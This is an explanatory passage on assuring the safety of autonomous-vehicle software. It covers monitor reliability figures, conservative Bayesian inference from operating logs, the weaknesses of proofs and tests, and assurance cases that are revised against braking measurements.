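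Rife and colleagues show how such a case might reach a system failure risk of about one in a billion by multiplying two probabilities. In their example, testing before service leaves at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous bug in the autopilot, and the monitor misses at most 1 in 100,000 such bugs. Testing the whole system to one in a billion would take 3 billion clean runs, while testing the monitor to its required level would take about 300,000. But the monitor's figure has to hold for bugs that escaped earlier testing, which may be the hardest to detect, and their first trials used only three such bugs. They also assume that the fallback never fails. If it failed once in 1,000 activations, the overall risk would be about a hundred times higher.

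Operating records that lack detail can give misleading support. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows or overrides each proposed action. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the design evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the monitor meets its target. The method then starts from the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

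Suppose an assessor has reached the required 95% confidence in the monitor, which then fails once. If the assessor knows only that it failed, enough further clean decisions can restore that confidence. If the assessor also knows that the monitor missed a danger, the confidence may never return, because a sufficiently sceptical assessor can suppose that a good monitor errs only by intervening needlessly. Leaving the type of failure out of the log therefore makes the monitor look better, even under a method meant to be cautious. This permanent loss of confidence is an extreme result, and it disappears if the assessor has evidence that good monitors occasionally make both kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad also note that successive decisions may be linked, so ten decisions a second during one approach to a wall are not ten independent successes.

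Each kind of evidence has a serious weakness. The proof applies to a model, and a real vehicle with worn brakes may behave differently. The tests cover only situations that somebody thought of or knew how to sample, and the testers may overlook the same situations the designers did. Operating records accumulate slowly and mostly during uneventful driving, and people bear the risk in the meantime. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that demonstrating the most demanding targets by failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing, so much of the support has to come from other evidence.

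Combining the three helps only if their errors are independent. If the proof, the simulator and the test oracle all assume braking at 5 m/s², their agreement is not evidence that the brakes can achieve it. The assurance case should therefore specify, for every assumption, a separate measurement and the value at which the claim no longer holds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats the case as a document that engineers keep revising during operation, with safety performance indicators to check its claims. For the braking vehicle, one such indicator would be the deceleration measured at every hard stop. If it fell below 5 m/s², the operator would have to repair the brakes or change the trigger before relying on the proof again.
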